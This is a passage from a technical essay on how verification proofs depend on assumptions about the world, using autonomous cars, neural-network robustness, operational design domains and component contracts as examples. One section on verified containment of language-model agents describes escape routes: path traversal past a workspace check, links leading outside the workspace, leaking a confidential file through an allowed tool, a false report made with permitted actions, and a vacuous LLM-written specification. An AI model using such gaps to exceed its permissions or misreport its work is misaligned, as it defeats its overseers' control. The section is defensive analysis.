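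Engineers could let the agent believe "safe" only when the sensors can see enough empty road to stop in, instead of whenever they report no obstacle. The agent would then have to believe that the road is clear, rather than merely not believe that it is blocked. In the fog, it would have to slow to about 14 metres per second, at which the car can stop within 20 metres. Bad sensors make the weaker condition easier to meet, because a car with its camera unplugged never believes that there is an obstacle. The stronger condition avoids this problem, but it makes protection from a collision depend on the car's estimate of how far it can see. If that estimate is wrong, the car can crash even though its choices are correct given its beliefs.

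Dennis and colleagues reply that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". They hold that nobody can be certain of the effects, because no model captures the real world completely. They consider it most important that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

This reply describes the theorem accurately, and the distinction is useful after an accident. In the fog case, it gives investigators reason to examine the sensors rather than the decision program. But the reply does not answer the objection for anyone who wants to know whether the car will crash, because they also need evidence that the agent's beliefs are accurate, which the proof does not provide.

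The amount of this other evidence grows as the verified part shrinks. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Fisher explained that proof methods do not scale well, so the aim is to keep the rational agent as small as possible. Other components then turn camera images into beliefs, and in many cars one of these components is a neural network.

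### Small changes to an image

A neural network that recognises objects uses the pixel values in an image to calculate a score for each class, such as "child" or "empty road", and its answer is the class with the highest score. It has no list of beliefs to inspect, but researchers can still verify conditions on its inputs and outputs. A common one is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the answer.

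The network is locally robust at an image x₀ if it gives the same class to every image x in which each pixel i satisfies |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε, where brightness values lie between 0 and 1 and ε (epsilon) is a small chosen number. With ε = 0.01, each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to a hundredth of the full range, independently of the others. The permitted images form a box around x₀.

A verifier has to show that no image in the box gives another class an equal or higher score. Many tools do this by calculating bounds. Suppose that the right class leads its rival by 0.5 + max(0, x) − x, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. Bounding the two terms separately, max(0, x) is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so the lead is at least −0.5, which is too weak to prove that the right class wins. The tool can then split the problem at zero. If x is positive, max(0, x) equals x, and the lead is exactly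 0.5. If x is negative or zero, the lead is 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.5, so the right class wins in both cases. Real networks contain many such max functions, and the number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of functions.

An annual competition tracks how well tools cope with this. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and by July 2026 there were eleven (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each task consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing. The time limits for one set of tasks may total at most six hours, so a set of 100 images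 allows an average of at most 3.6 minutes per image.

The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds and splits the problem where the bounds are too weak. Its software library can handle large modern designs, including transformers, the type of network behind language models. Even so, Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

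A proof of local robustness covers one box around one image. Faster tools would not settle whether the images a car's camera records on the road fall inside the verified boxes. Fog might raise the brightness of a dark coat from 0.1 to 0.5, which is forty times the permitted change when ε is 0.01. Even in clear weather, a pixel that showed grey road may show a white shoe in the next frame as the car moves, and one such pixel is enough to put the image outside the box.

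Engineers also cannot just enlarge the boxes. At ε = 0.5, the box around every image contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. The network gives that grey image a single class, so it cannot be robust at both a picture of a child and a picture of an empty road. Differences between individual pixels are a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. A proof about fog would need a precondition that describes foggy images, and writing one is about as hard as specifying which images contain a child.

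### Closing the loop

Local robustness also concerns a single image and a single answer. In a moving car, the answer affects the brakes, which change the car's position and therefore the next image, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may be harmless at 200 metres but may be fatal at 36 metres. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a requirement on the whole system, such as a minimum distance, and deriving from it what the network has to get right.

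The cruise-control study builds on a closed-loop proof of this kind, although its cars do not use neural networks. Dennis and colleagues took their safety rule from Loos and colleagues, who did model the world. In that model, the positions and speeds of two cars follow the ordinary equations of motion. The car in front may accelerate or brake freely within fixed limits. The car behind may do the same only while its distance is safe, and otherwise must brake with at least a minimum force unless it has already stopped.

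The distance is safe if the car behind could accelerate for its whole reaction time, then brake at its minimum rate, and still stop behind the place where the car in front would stop if it braked as hard as it could. Suppose both cars are going 20 m/s, the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the car behind has a reaction time of half a second, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and can always brake at 6 m/s² or more. In the worst case, the car behind covers 10.25 metres while reacting, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 36.75 metres to stop, while the car in front stops in 25 metres. The minimum safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. If a slippery road reduces the rear car's minimum braking to 4 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 40 metres.

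Loos and colleagues used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to prove that cars which obey the rule never collide. They started with two cars in one lane and extended the result to any number of cars and lanes. Dennis and colleagues wanted to add their own agent, which also tries to drive at the speed limit and to follow the British rules on overtaking, without losing this guarantee. The combined argument runs as follows:

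- The agent accelerates only when it believes "safe".
- It believes "safe" only when the distance is safe.
- Cars that obey the rule about safe distances never collide.

Model checking established the first statement and KeYmaera the last, but the statement in between is an assumption. The reported proof also omits part of the rule, which requires the car to brake when the distance is not safe. The property that the team reports for a single lane covers only acceleration, so a car that kept a steady speed until it hit the one in front would satisfy it. The program does contain an instruction to brake, so the car may still brake when it should, but the reported proof does not show this.

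If a neural network supplied the belief "safe", the middle statement would connect images with distances. In the example, it would require a distance of more than 22 metres whenever the network reports "safe". To prove this, engineers would need a model of how the scene, the lens and the weather produce an image. Writing down the property has also been difficult. Ladner and colleagues note that the first version of the competition's specification language could not describe properties that apply the same network several times, as is needed for a series of driving decisions. A new version, released in 2026, allows several networks and nonlinear arithmetic in one specification, but engineers still have to supply the equations for the road and the camera.

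### A verified boundary around an AI agent

AI agents built on language models can read files, run programs and send messages, but nobody can list such a model's beliefs and check its choices against them. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) therefore verify the framework, which is the ordinary software that receives the model's output and carries out the actions. They prove nothing about the model itself. They keep the framework fixed and let the model decide anything at all, whereas Dennis and colleagues tried every input on their list with a fixed decision-maker.

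Moon and Varshney's example is PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework. A programmer describes an agent's work as a graph, and the action each node produces determines which node runs next. In their Dafny model, the AI is a procedure with no body that may return any value of the type "Action", which has four variants. They specify nothing else about the AI, so the verifier has to prove that the policy holds for every possible action.

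The policy has three rules:

- The framework reads a file only if its path is under a chosen workspace folder.
- It calls a tool only if the tool is on a list of allowed tools.
- It takes another step only if it has not reached a fixed limit.

If the model produces a forbidden action, the framework rejects it, and the proof treats the rejection as an event with no effect.

The proof compares an abstract description of the framework, which obeys the policy, with a more detailed description of how the software operates. Moon and Varshney show that the two start in matching states and that every step of the detailed version matches a step of the abstract version, with the same action and a corresponding event. By induction, every run of the detailed version obeys the policy, however long it is. Language models wrote much of the formal text, and Dafny checked the proof for each path through the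 graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python.

The result does not depend on how the model was trained or how capable it is, because a more capable model still has only the same four kinds of action. It does depend on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which requires everything the agent can do to the outside world to pass through the verified interface. If the agent can also call Python directly or reach the network by another route, the proof does not cover those actions. The proof also omits timing, simultaneous operations, and faults in the operating system or hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which restricts the whole process at a lower level.

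Some omissions lie within the interface itself. The published theorem requires each recorded path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If the folder is "/work" and the check only compares text, the path "/work/../secrets" passes, although most systems would interpret it as a folder outside the workspace. A link inside the workspace may also lead to a file elsewhere, which the proof cannot detect because it contains no model of the file system. The specification of behaviour, "every recorded path starts with /work", therefore does not guarantee the requirement on the environment, "the agent never reads a file outside the workspace".

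Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. An agent might read a confidential file in the workspace and pass its contents to an allowed tool that publishes them. The three PocketFlow rules would not prevent this, though the method can handle stricter policies because a rule may refer to the details of an action and to what has happened before. The method does not cover properties of content, so an agent that writes a false report using only permitted actions complies with the policy.

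Moon and Varshney found another weakness when they applied their system to an agent that retrieves documents. The policy template included a record of tool calls but did not mention reading documents, which was this agent's sensitive action. In one version, the language model that wrote the specification had access to the agent's code and left the record of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded call must be on the allowed list was therefore true because there were no calls to check, and nothing in the specification restricted the documents. Dafny and three additional checks meant to catch poor specifications all accepted the proof. When the language model did not have access to the code, it used the tool-call record to represent documents, and the rule did restrict them.

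The strength of such a guarantee depends mainly on which actions the framework offers. If the agent can only read files from one folder, the proof rules out a great deal. If the agent can run any command on the computer, the same kind of proof could succeed but would hardly limit what the agent can do.

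## Assumed operating conditions and their kinds

The proof about PocketFlow assumes that the agent can act only through the verified framework. The argument about the car in fog assumes that the car's belief "safe" is accurate, and Jackson's argument about the lift assumes that the lift car coasts 8 inches. These assumptions concern software, sensors and machinery, but each has to be true of the actual system before a proof about a model supports a conclusion about that system.

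### From a model to a deployed system

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, define this role exactly for cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical things such as cars or drones. An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of a model m and of the material x that engineers prepared beforehand, such as training data or test records. An operational guarantee, G, is a property of a real system w in the conditions e that it meets in use. An assumption, A, is a statement about all four, and it connects the two guarantees:

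(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here u stands for the combination of w, e, m and x. In words, if the model has the abstract guarantee and the assumption holds for this model and system in these conditions, then the real system has the operational guarantee.

Suppose m describes the car from the earlier braking example on a dry road. Ĝ is the result that the modelled car stops after 35 metres, short of an obstacle 40 metres ahead. The material x includes the test-track record from which engineers took the braking figure of 8 m/s². G is the statement that a real car stops short of a real obstacle on tonight's road. A is the assumption that the real car travels no faster than the modelled one, detects the obstacle at least as early, and brakes at least as promptly and as hard. On the slippery road, Ĝ is still true, but A is false and the car crashes.

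Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition, but in their formula it is part of a sufficient condition. For example, if tonight's road allows braking at 7 m/s², assumption A is false, but the car still stops in time because it needs only about 38.6 metres.

The φ in a verification theorem "if φ, then ψ" is only part of A. It describes a modelled environment, and the whole theorem is the abstract guarantee. For that guarantee to apply to a real car, A must include the assumptions that the real road satisfies φ and that the real brakes and computer behave like the modelled ones.

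Li and colleagues require that an assumption could turn out to be either true or false. This excludes "the environment behaves reasonably", because no observation would count against it. "No distribution shift" meets their condition. It means that sensor data recorded in use follow the same statistical pattern as the data used to train and calibrate the model. This assumption may fail when a detector calibrated on summer photographs is used in snow, and a statistical test can compare the snow images with the summer ones.

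### What published guarantees assume

To find out which assumptions researchers make, Li and colleagues studied 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled them by subject, with labels they developed from the papers.

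| Category of assumption | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The mathematical form of the model, its accuracy, and properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other agents, human behaviour, faults, and outside tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Laws of motion, limits of motors and brakes, starting states, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Delays, noise and gaps in measurements; reliability of learned detectors |

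An assumption could have several labels, so the percentages are shares of 637 labels, not of the 423 assumptions.

Two labels, one for the model's mathematical form and one for its accuracy, make up half the total. Tests in simulation can leave an inaccurate model undetected, because a simulator is also a model. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, describes a robotic arm for catching debris in space, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements. Some appeared to be satisfied in simulation, but experiments on a physical test rig revealed hardware limits that the simulation had not shown.

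Only 7.1% of the labels concerned the surroundings and the other agents in them. Li and colleagues were more struck by how rarely papers stated conditions on sensing, perception and neural networks. Safety was the most common guarantee, accounting for 27% of the guarantee labels. Yet conditions on perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety than of those behind performance, even though failing to detect an obstacle can obviously make a car unsafe. Papers that used neural networks mostly treated them as ordinary mathematical functions and stated no conditions specific to them.

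Li and colleagues' example of a well-stated condition comes from a safety guarantee by Yang and Ozay that allows for missing measurements. The guarantee assumes that at most a given number of measurements are missing in any window of a given length. Suppose a sensor takes ten readings a second, and at most two in any ten are missing. Even if those two are consecutive, a reading arrives at least every 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s covers 6 metres. Assuming only that 80% of readings arrive is much weaker, because it would allow 20 of every 100 readings to go missing in a row, leaving the car without information for 2.1 seconds, or 42 metres. The windowed condition is also easy for a program to check by counting the missing readings.

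Many of the safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states. For example, the proof for the car-following rule assumes that the cars start a safe distance apart. If a driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, the proof does not cover what happens next, even if both cars then behave exactly as the model describes.

The papers also tended to express uncertainty as fixed limits, such as a maximum sensor error, which do not indicate how often reality exceeds them. Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities:

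Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over what happens in operation (Ω), and the outer one is over the data that engineers collect (D). With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula means that if engineers repeated the data collection many times, at least 95% of the data sets would lead to a system that meets its guarantee on at least 99% of its runs. The team also wants authors to report how a guarantee changes as its assumptions are relaxed, so that readers could see, for instance, how much a third missing measurement would weaken it.

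The survey's percentages are rough because labelling is a matter of judgement. Li and colleagues warn that their label for the model's mathematical form may have included assumptions about sensing or perception. They selected papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favours modelling, and left out research on security, scheduling and interaction between people and machines, so the selection may explain why assumptions about human behaviour are rare. Some authors may also have known their assumptions but lacked the space to print them, so the survey shows what papers omit more reliably than what engineers overlook.

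### Laws, hypotheses and expectations

Li and colleagues sort assumptions by subject. Knowing which assumptions can stop being true is also useful to someone who has to rely on a guarantee for years. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes the laws of nature from what he calls domain hypotheses and expectations, using an electronic handbrake as an example.

A law of nature, such as the formula v²/2a for braking distance, holds everywhere and at all times. An engineer may still state the law wrongly, or apply the formula where deceleration is not constant.

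A domain hypothesis describes how things happen to be. Van Lamsweerde's example is that nobody uses handbrakes below −50 °C, which may be true of every customer until the manufacturer starts selling cars in Yakutia. A hypothesis can become false when a system moves or its surroundings change, often for every copy of the system in that place at once.

Anyone can fail to meet an expectation at any time. For example, a nurse may move away from the buzzer, or a driver who wants to start may not press the accelerator. Instructions and training make expectations more likely to hold, but they do not affect conditions such as the temperature.

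Engineers can mistake a hypothesis for a law. The handbrake should release when the driver wants to start, but its software cannot detect this intention, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up. This relies on the engine speeding up only when someone presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioner also makes the engine speed up, and the brake releases without anyone touching the pedal. Van Lamsweerde cites a similar explanation for an accident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. The braking logic may have relied on the wheels turning exactly when the aircraft is moving along the runway, but on a wet runway tyres can slide on a film of water without turning.

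He recommends finding such errors through obstacle analysis, in which engineers negate an assumption and look for circumstances that would make the negation true. They continue until they reach causes specific enough for experts to judge how likely and how serious they are. For example, engineers who negate "the engine speeds up only when someone presses the accelerator" would ask what else makes an engine speed up, and someone who knows cars will think of the air conditioner.

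### Stated, tacit and unknown assumptions

Obstacle analysis works on assumptions that somebody has noticed. A stated assumption is written in the documents, where anyone can dispute it. A tacit assumption is not written there, but the people who rely on it would recognise it if asked. Accurate sensing appears to be a tacit assumption in many of the papers that Li and colleagues read. An unknown assumption is one that nobody involved has thought of, such as the assumption at Thule that only missiles would return a strong radar echo from beyond the horizon. Reviewers can turn tacit assumptions into stated ones by asking questions, but people usually discover unknown ones through accidents, tests in unfamiliar conditions, or a newcomer with different knowledge.

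The developers of some systems, such as the verified operating-system kernel seL4, publish a list of their assumptions. A computer can check that the conclusion follows from the listed statements by logic alone, as Jackson required. The list is then complete in the sense that the proof needs no other premise.

This does not show that the list includes everything in the world that could affect the result. To prove that it does, engineers would need a complete description of everything that could affect the system, and proving that description complete would take a still larger one, with the same problem. Van Lamsweerde notes that it is hard even to decide where to stop looking. Air conditioning seemed to have nothing to do with handbrakes, and he asks whether a handbrake designer should also consider car thieves.

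Engineers can avoid an open-ended list by assuming an outcome instead of its causes. "Full braking slows the car by at least 6.7 m/s²" rules out weaker braking from any cause, whether ice, worn tyres, a steep hill or something nobody has thought of. But a driver cannot check it before setting off. "The road is dry and level, and the tyres have at least 3 millimetres of tread" is easier to check, but it implies the deceleration only if nothing else interferes. A useful argument therefore needs both statements, and evidence that the checkable conditions nearly always produce the outcome the proof requires.

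### The operational design domain

Makers of automated cars write down the conditions in which their systems are meant to drive, called the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering association SAE International and last revised in April 2021. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, quotes the 2018 edition, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on surroundings, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the 2021 edition in much the same terms.

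J3016 ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). An ODD belongs to a feature, so one car can have several. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, gives the example of a Level 3 feature that drives in dense traffic on motorway-type roads and hands over to a person when the traffic clears. Another is a Level 4 feature that drives without human help inside a mapped part of a city centre. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

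ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to write an ODD. It divides the conditions into scenery (things that stay in place), environmental conditions such as weather and light, and dynamic elements such as traffic. The following extract uses headings from the standard, with invented entries for a city shuttle.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Zones | Inside the mapped city centre |
| Junctions | Crossroads with traffic lights; no roundabouts |
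| Drivable area surface | Asphalt or concrete, without ice |
| Rainfall | Up to 2.5 mm per hour |
| Snowfall | None |
| Illumination | Daylight or lit streets |
| Traffic agents | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Subject vehicle | Up to 40 km/h; up to 30 km/h in rain |

Under the standard, boundaries should be objective, so the rainfall entry gives a figure instead of "light rain". The last entry is conditional because the permitted speed depends on the weather.

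ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which describes the place where a system is supposed to work. If the city has snow on ten days a year, its target domain includes snow, which the shuttle's ODD excludes. By comparing the two before buying the shuttle, the city council can see that it will need a replacement service on those days. What the shuttle should do if snow begins during a trip is a separate problem. ISO also acknowledges that in practice no ODD covers everything that can occur in the target domain.

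*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) reports that engineers use ODDs throughout development to derive design requirements, generate test scenarios and analyse risks. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites a comparison of published ODD classifications, which found that all were related to J3016 but differed slightly in their categories. Ship designers have adapted the ODD into an "operational envelope", which also includes what the human operators can do.

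### What other road users may do

The shuttle's ODD includes pedestrians but doesn't specify how suddenly one may step into the road. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) explain why assumptions about the behaviour of others are hard to avoid. Under the British Highway Code, for example, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. To turn this into a rule for a machine, engineers have to assume something about how the other driver might behave, and if that assumption is wrong, the safety of the whole system is in doubt.

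IEEE 2846, a standard first published in 2022 and amended by IEEE in 2025, deals with these assumptions. An overview from its working group, IEEE (2022), explains that the standard sets a minimum list of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. Behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. For each of several common situations, the standard names the quantities that designers must limit. When a car follows another, they have to assume a maximum for the braking of the one in front:

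β(t) ≤ β_max

Here β(t) is that car's deceleration at time t. For a pedestrian near a crossing, the limits include those on walking speed and on how quickly the person can change direction. A companion document, IEEE (2024), gives guidance on choosing values for the limits, updating them as a situation develops, and checking them.

The value assumed for pedestrian speed greatly affects how a car can drive. The working group's review of earlier research includes an average walking speed of 1.5 m/s at a crossing without signals, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere at junctions, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for people running. Suppose a pedestrian is 6 metres from the path of a car that needs half a second to react and can brake at 8 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, the pedestrian reaches the car's path after 4 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 3 seconds to stop, so it can wait to see what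 the pedestrian does. At 4.6 m/s, the pedestrian arrives after 1.3 seconds, and only a car travelling at 6.4 m/s (23 km/h) or less could stop by then. At 12.4 m/s, the pedestrian arrives before the car starts braking. Allowing for every pedestrian to sprint would make it hardly possible to drive in a city, but a car that allowed only for average walking speed would sometimes hit a running child.

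Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which the company Mobileye published in 2017, turns such limits into driving rules. Its rule for following another car is the one that Koopman and colleagues examined. The minimum safe distance d is

d = v₁t + ½pt² + (v₁ + pt)²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, p is its greatest acceleration during that time, b₁ is the weakest braking it guarantees, and b₂ is the hardest braking of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero. Most of these quantities describe the automated car itself, and its maker can measure or control them to some extent. The assumption about the other driver is b₂.

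In the earlier example, b₂ was 8 m/s² and the safe distance was 22 metres. The IEEE overview mentions a German rule under which designers may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². At that limit, the front car stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the safe distance rises to 27. But if the front car runs into the back of a lorry, it can stop far more abruptly than its brakes allow. If it stopped instantly, the car behind would need its full stopping distance of 47 metres. Such crashes happen, so a guarantee that assumes the 10 m/s² limit excludes a known danger as well as unrealistic ones.

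RSS is also meant to ensure only that the automated car doesn't cause a collision, since no rule for its own driving can stop another driver from running into it. Writing the rules as formulas lets engineers prove things about them, as IEEE's *Working Group Materials* point out for formal models of driving in general. Such a proof takes b₂ as given, so evidence for its value has to come from data on how people brake.

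### From an operating domain to a premise

An ODD has a different role from the φ of a theorem, though the two look alike. ISO describes an ODD as a specification of the driving system, whereas the target domain describes the surroundings. A maker that publishes an ODD claims that its system can drive safely wherever the ODD's conditions hold. This claim about where the system may run needs a supporting argument.

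A proof about braking needs statements about deceleration, distance and the movements of others. The shuttle's ODD mentions asphalt, rainfall and pedestrians. To connect them, engineers need an intermediate statement:

- The shuttle is inside its ODD.
- Whenever the shuttle is inside its ODD, φ is true.
- If φ is true, the shuttle does not collide.

The proof establishes the last statement, and checks on the weather and the map can establish the first, but the ODD does not establish the middle one. For example, if a lorry spills oil on a dry street in the mapped centre at noon, every entry in the extract is still satisfied, but the shuttle can no longer brake as the proof requires. The shuttle's own tyres and brakes matter just as much, and ISO 34503 treats conditions inside the vehicle in an annex, as an addition to the ODD.

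The entries also affect one another. When a car is driving at 30 km/h, rain or darkness alone may be harmless, but together they may hide a cyclist from the camera. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for guidance on the new UN rules, says that such dependencies exist between the values of attributes as well as between the attributes themselves. A list that gives a separate range for each attribute permits every combination of values within those ranges, so the maker has to show that all the combinations are safe or exclude the unsafe ones.

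Much of the evidence for the intermediate statement comes from tests. ISO distinguishes an ODD from a scenario, which adds events and the behaviour of traffic. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) lists 21 driving behaviours for motorways, cities and transport hubs, and combines them with values from the ODD to produce families of concrete tests. If an ODD had ten attributes with three values each, and every behaviour applied to every combination, there would be about 1.2 million cases before anyone had chosen speeds and distances. Testers can run only a selection, which may support the statement that φ holds throughout the ODD but cannot prove it.

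On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, which rely on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use; regulators have not asked for a proof. The draft rules emphasised defining the ODD, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules do not yet include a common classification for describing an ODD, an omission noted in a May 2026 working-group document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Two makers may therefore describe the same wet street in different terms, and an authority comparing their claims has to work out which physical conditions each description allows.

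## How strong an assumption may be, and when a proof becomes empty

Makers may also differ in how much they assume about the same street, and stronger assumptions make a proof easier. The earlier car travels at 20 m/s, reacts in half a second and has 40 metres to stop. Its proof succeeds if its maker assumes that full braking gives a deceleration of at least 8 m/s². If the maker assumes at least 10 m/s², even a car that takes one second to react would pass, because it stops within 40 metres. If the maker assumes that no obstacle ever appears, a car without brakes would pass.

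A stronger assumption excludes more of the conditions the system might face, so the proof has fewer cases to cover and the guarantee applies in fewer situations. The proof for the slow-reacting car is valid for roads that allow braking at 10 m/s², but on a road that allows only 8 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

Engineers often arrive at strong assumptions gradually. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) describes the usual procedure. Engineers first check a component in an environment that may do anything at the interface. If the tool returns a counterexample they consider unrealistic, they add an assumption to exclude it and check again, often several times. Each assumption may seem reasonable, but any of them can exclude behaviour that occurs in the real environment.

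### Contracts between components

The parts of a large system often come from different suppliers, so engineers attach assumptions and guarantees to each part. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of behaviours in which the part's surroundings do what the supplier assumes, and G is the set in which the part does what the supplier promises. A part satisfies the contract if all its behaviours in A are also in G.

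The contract demands nothing of behaviours outside A, so engineers can add them all to G without changing which parts satisfy it. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) calls the result the saturated form, and uses it to compare contracts. A contract (A₂, G₂) refines another contract (A₁, G₁) if

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

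The refined contract assumes no more than the original and guarantees at least as much. Any part that satisfies it also satisfies the original, so a buyer can safely use that part in place of one built to the original contract.

For example, a carmaker might ask for a braking system that stops the car from 20 m/s within 36 metres of detection on any road that allows braking at 8 m/s². One supplier's system reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the supplier promises a stop within 34 metres on any road that allows 6.7 m/s². This contract refines the carmaker's. Another supplier promises 33 metres on any road that allows 9 m/s². Although the distance is shorter, this contract does not refine the carmaker's because it does not cover roads that allow between 8 and 9 m/s².

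Two saturated contracts combine into a contract for the whole system:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

Here ¬ means "all behaviours outside". The second line requires the surroundings to satisfy both assumptions only in behaviours where both parts meet their contracts, so one part's guarantee can satisfy the other's assumption. Suppose a detector's supplier promises a signal at least 40 metres before any obstacle, assuming there is no fog. The brake supplier promises that the car will stop in time, assuming that it receives this signal and that the road allows braking at 6.7 m/s². The car's buyer then has to assume only that there is no fog and that the road allows this braking.

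*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls components incompatible if no environment satisfies all of their assumptions. For example, two night cameras would be incompatible if one needed the headlights on and the other needed them off.

### When each part relies on the other

The detector's guarantee does not depend on the brakes. Mutual dependence is harder to handle. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives an example with two components joined by wires. The first guarantees it never sends a 1, assuming it never receives a 2. The second guarantees it never sends a 2, assuming it never receives a 1. Together, these guarantees seem to imply that neither component ever sends its forbidden number.

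This does not follow if each contract is an ordinary if–then statement about the whole run. If both components send their forbidden numbers, both assumptions are false, so both statements are true. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport note that an if–then statement even allows a system to violate its guarantee first, if the environment violates the assumption later. They replace it with a stricter condition: the guarantee must stay true at least one step longer than the assumption.

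Under the stricter condition, the conclusion follows by induction. At the first step, neither component has received anything, so neither may send its forbidden number. If neither has sent it up to some step, both assumptions have held so far, so both guarantees must hold at the next step.

The induction works because a promise that something never happens can fail only at a definite step. It doesn't work for a promise that something will eventually happen, because there is no definite step at which that promise fails. For example, two automated cars at a junction might each guarantee to cross eventually, assuming that the other crosses eventually. If each waits for the other to go first, neither ever crosses, but both satisfy their contracts because both assumptions are false.

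### The weakest assumption

Since stronger assumptions narrow a guarantee, engineers may want the weakest assumption that is still sufficient. For the braking car, this is that it decelerates at no less than the earlier figure of about 6.7 m/s², the lowest deceleration a for which the braking distance of 400/(2a) metres fits into the 30 metres left after the delay.

An assumption only has to be sufficient for safety, but the weakest sufficient assumption is also necessary. Here, the car is safe on every road that allows this deceleration and crashes on every other road.

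Giannakopoulou and colleagues automated this search for finite-state programs. Let T be the component, P the property and E any environment. The weakest assumption A is the one for which

E ⊨ A if and only if E ‖ T ⊨ P

where E ‖ T means that the environment and the component run together and take part jointly in the events they share. Their tool gives one of three answers: the property holds in every environment, it holds in none, or it holds in exactly those environments that satisfy an assumption, which the tool then generates.

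In one example, a program called the Writer shares a variable with its environment. A lock protects the variable, and only one of the two can hold the lock at a time. The Writer takes the lock, updates the variable and releases the lock. The property to prove is that the Writer and the environment never update the variable at the same time.

The tool first lets the environment do anything in any order, and collects all violations in a single error state. Working backwards, the tool also treats a state as an error if the Writer can move from it to the error state by itself, because no environment can prevent that violation. The system enters such a state as soon as the environment starts an update without the lock, because the Writer can then take the lock and start its own update. The tool then deletes the error state and all moves into it. The remaining moves form the assumption, which is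 that the environment updates the variable only while it holds the lock. If the starting state had become an error, no environment could have made the component safe.

The team also applied the tool to software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. A developer suspected that one component might read a shared variable before another had cleared it, but could not produce a run in which this happened. The tool generated a 7-state assumption from a 524-state model. The assumption required the other component to take a lock before reading the variable and hold the lock until it had cleared the variable. That component's design satisfied the assumption, which gave the developers more confidence in the design.

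In the worst case, the amount of computation needed grows exponentially with the number of states. The resulting assumption may also be useless in practice. Giannakopoulou and colleagues mention an assumption that the environment holds a lock forever, which would suggest that something is wrong with the component. Similarly, for the car without brakes, the weakest assumption is that no obstacle ever appears.

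The environment of a component can include other parts of the same machine. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses weakest assumptions for systems with learned components, where they can serve as conditions on what a neural network must report. Seshia and colleagues also want assumptions that a system can check efficiently while it runs and that a human operator can understand, and they accept that engineers may therefore have to choose one stronger than the weakest.

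### Measuring what a system tolerates

The figure of 6.7 m/s² applies only if the car detects the obstacle at 40 metres. If the detection distance d can vary too, the weakest assumption becomes (d − 10) × a ≥ 200.

| Distance at detection | Deceleration the road must allow |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 10 m/s² |
| 35 m | 8 m/s² |
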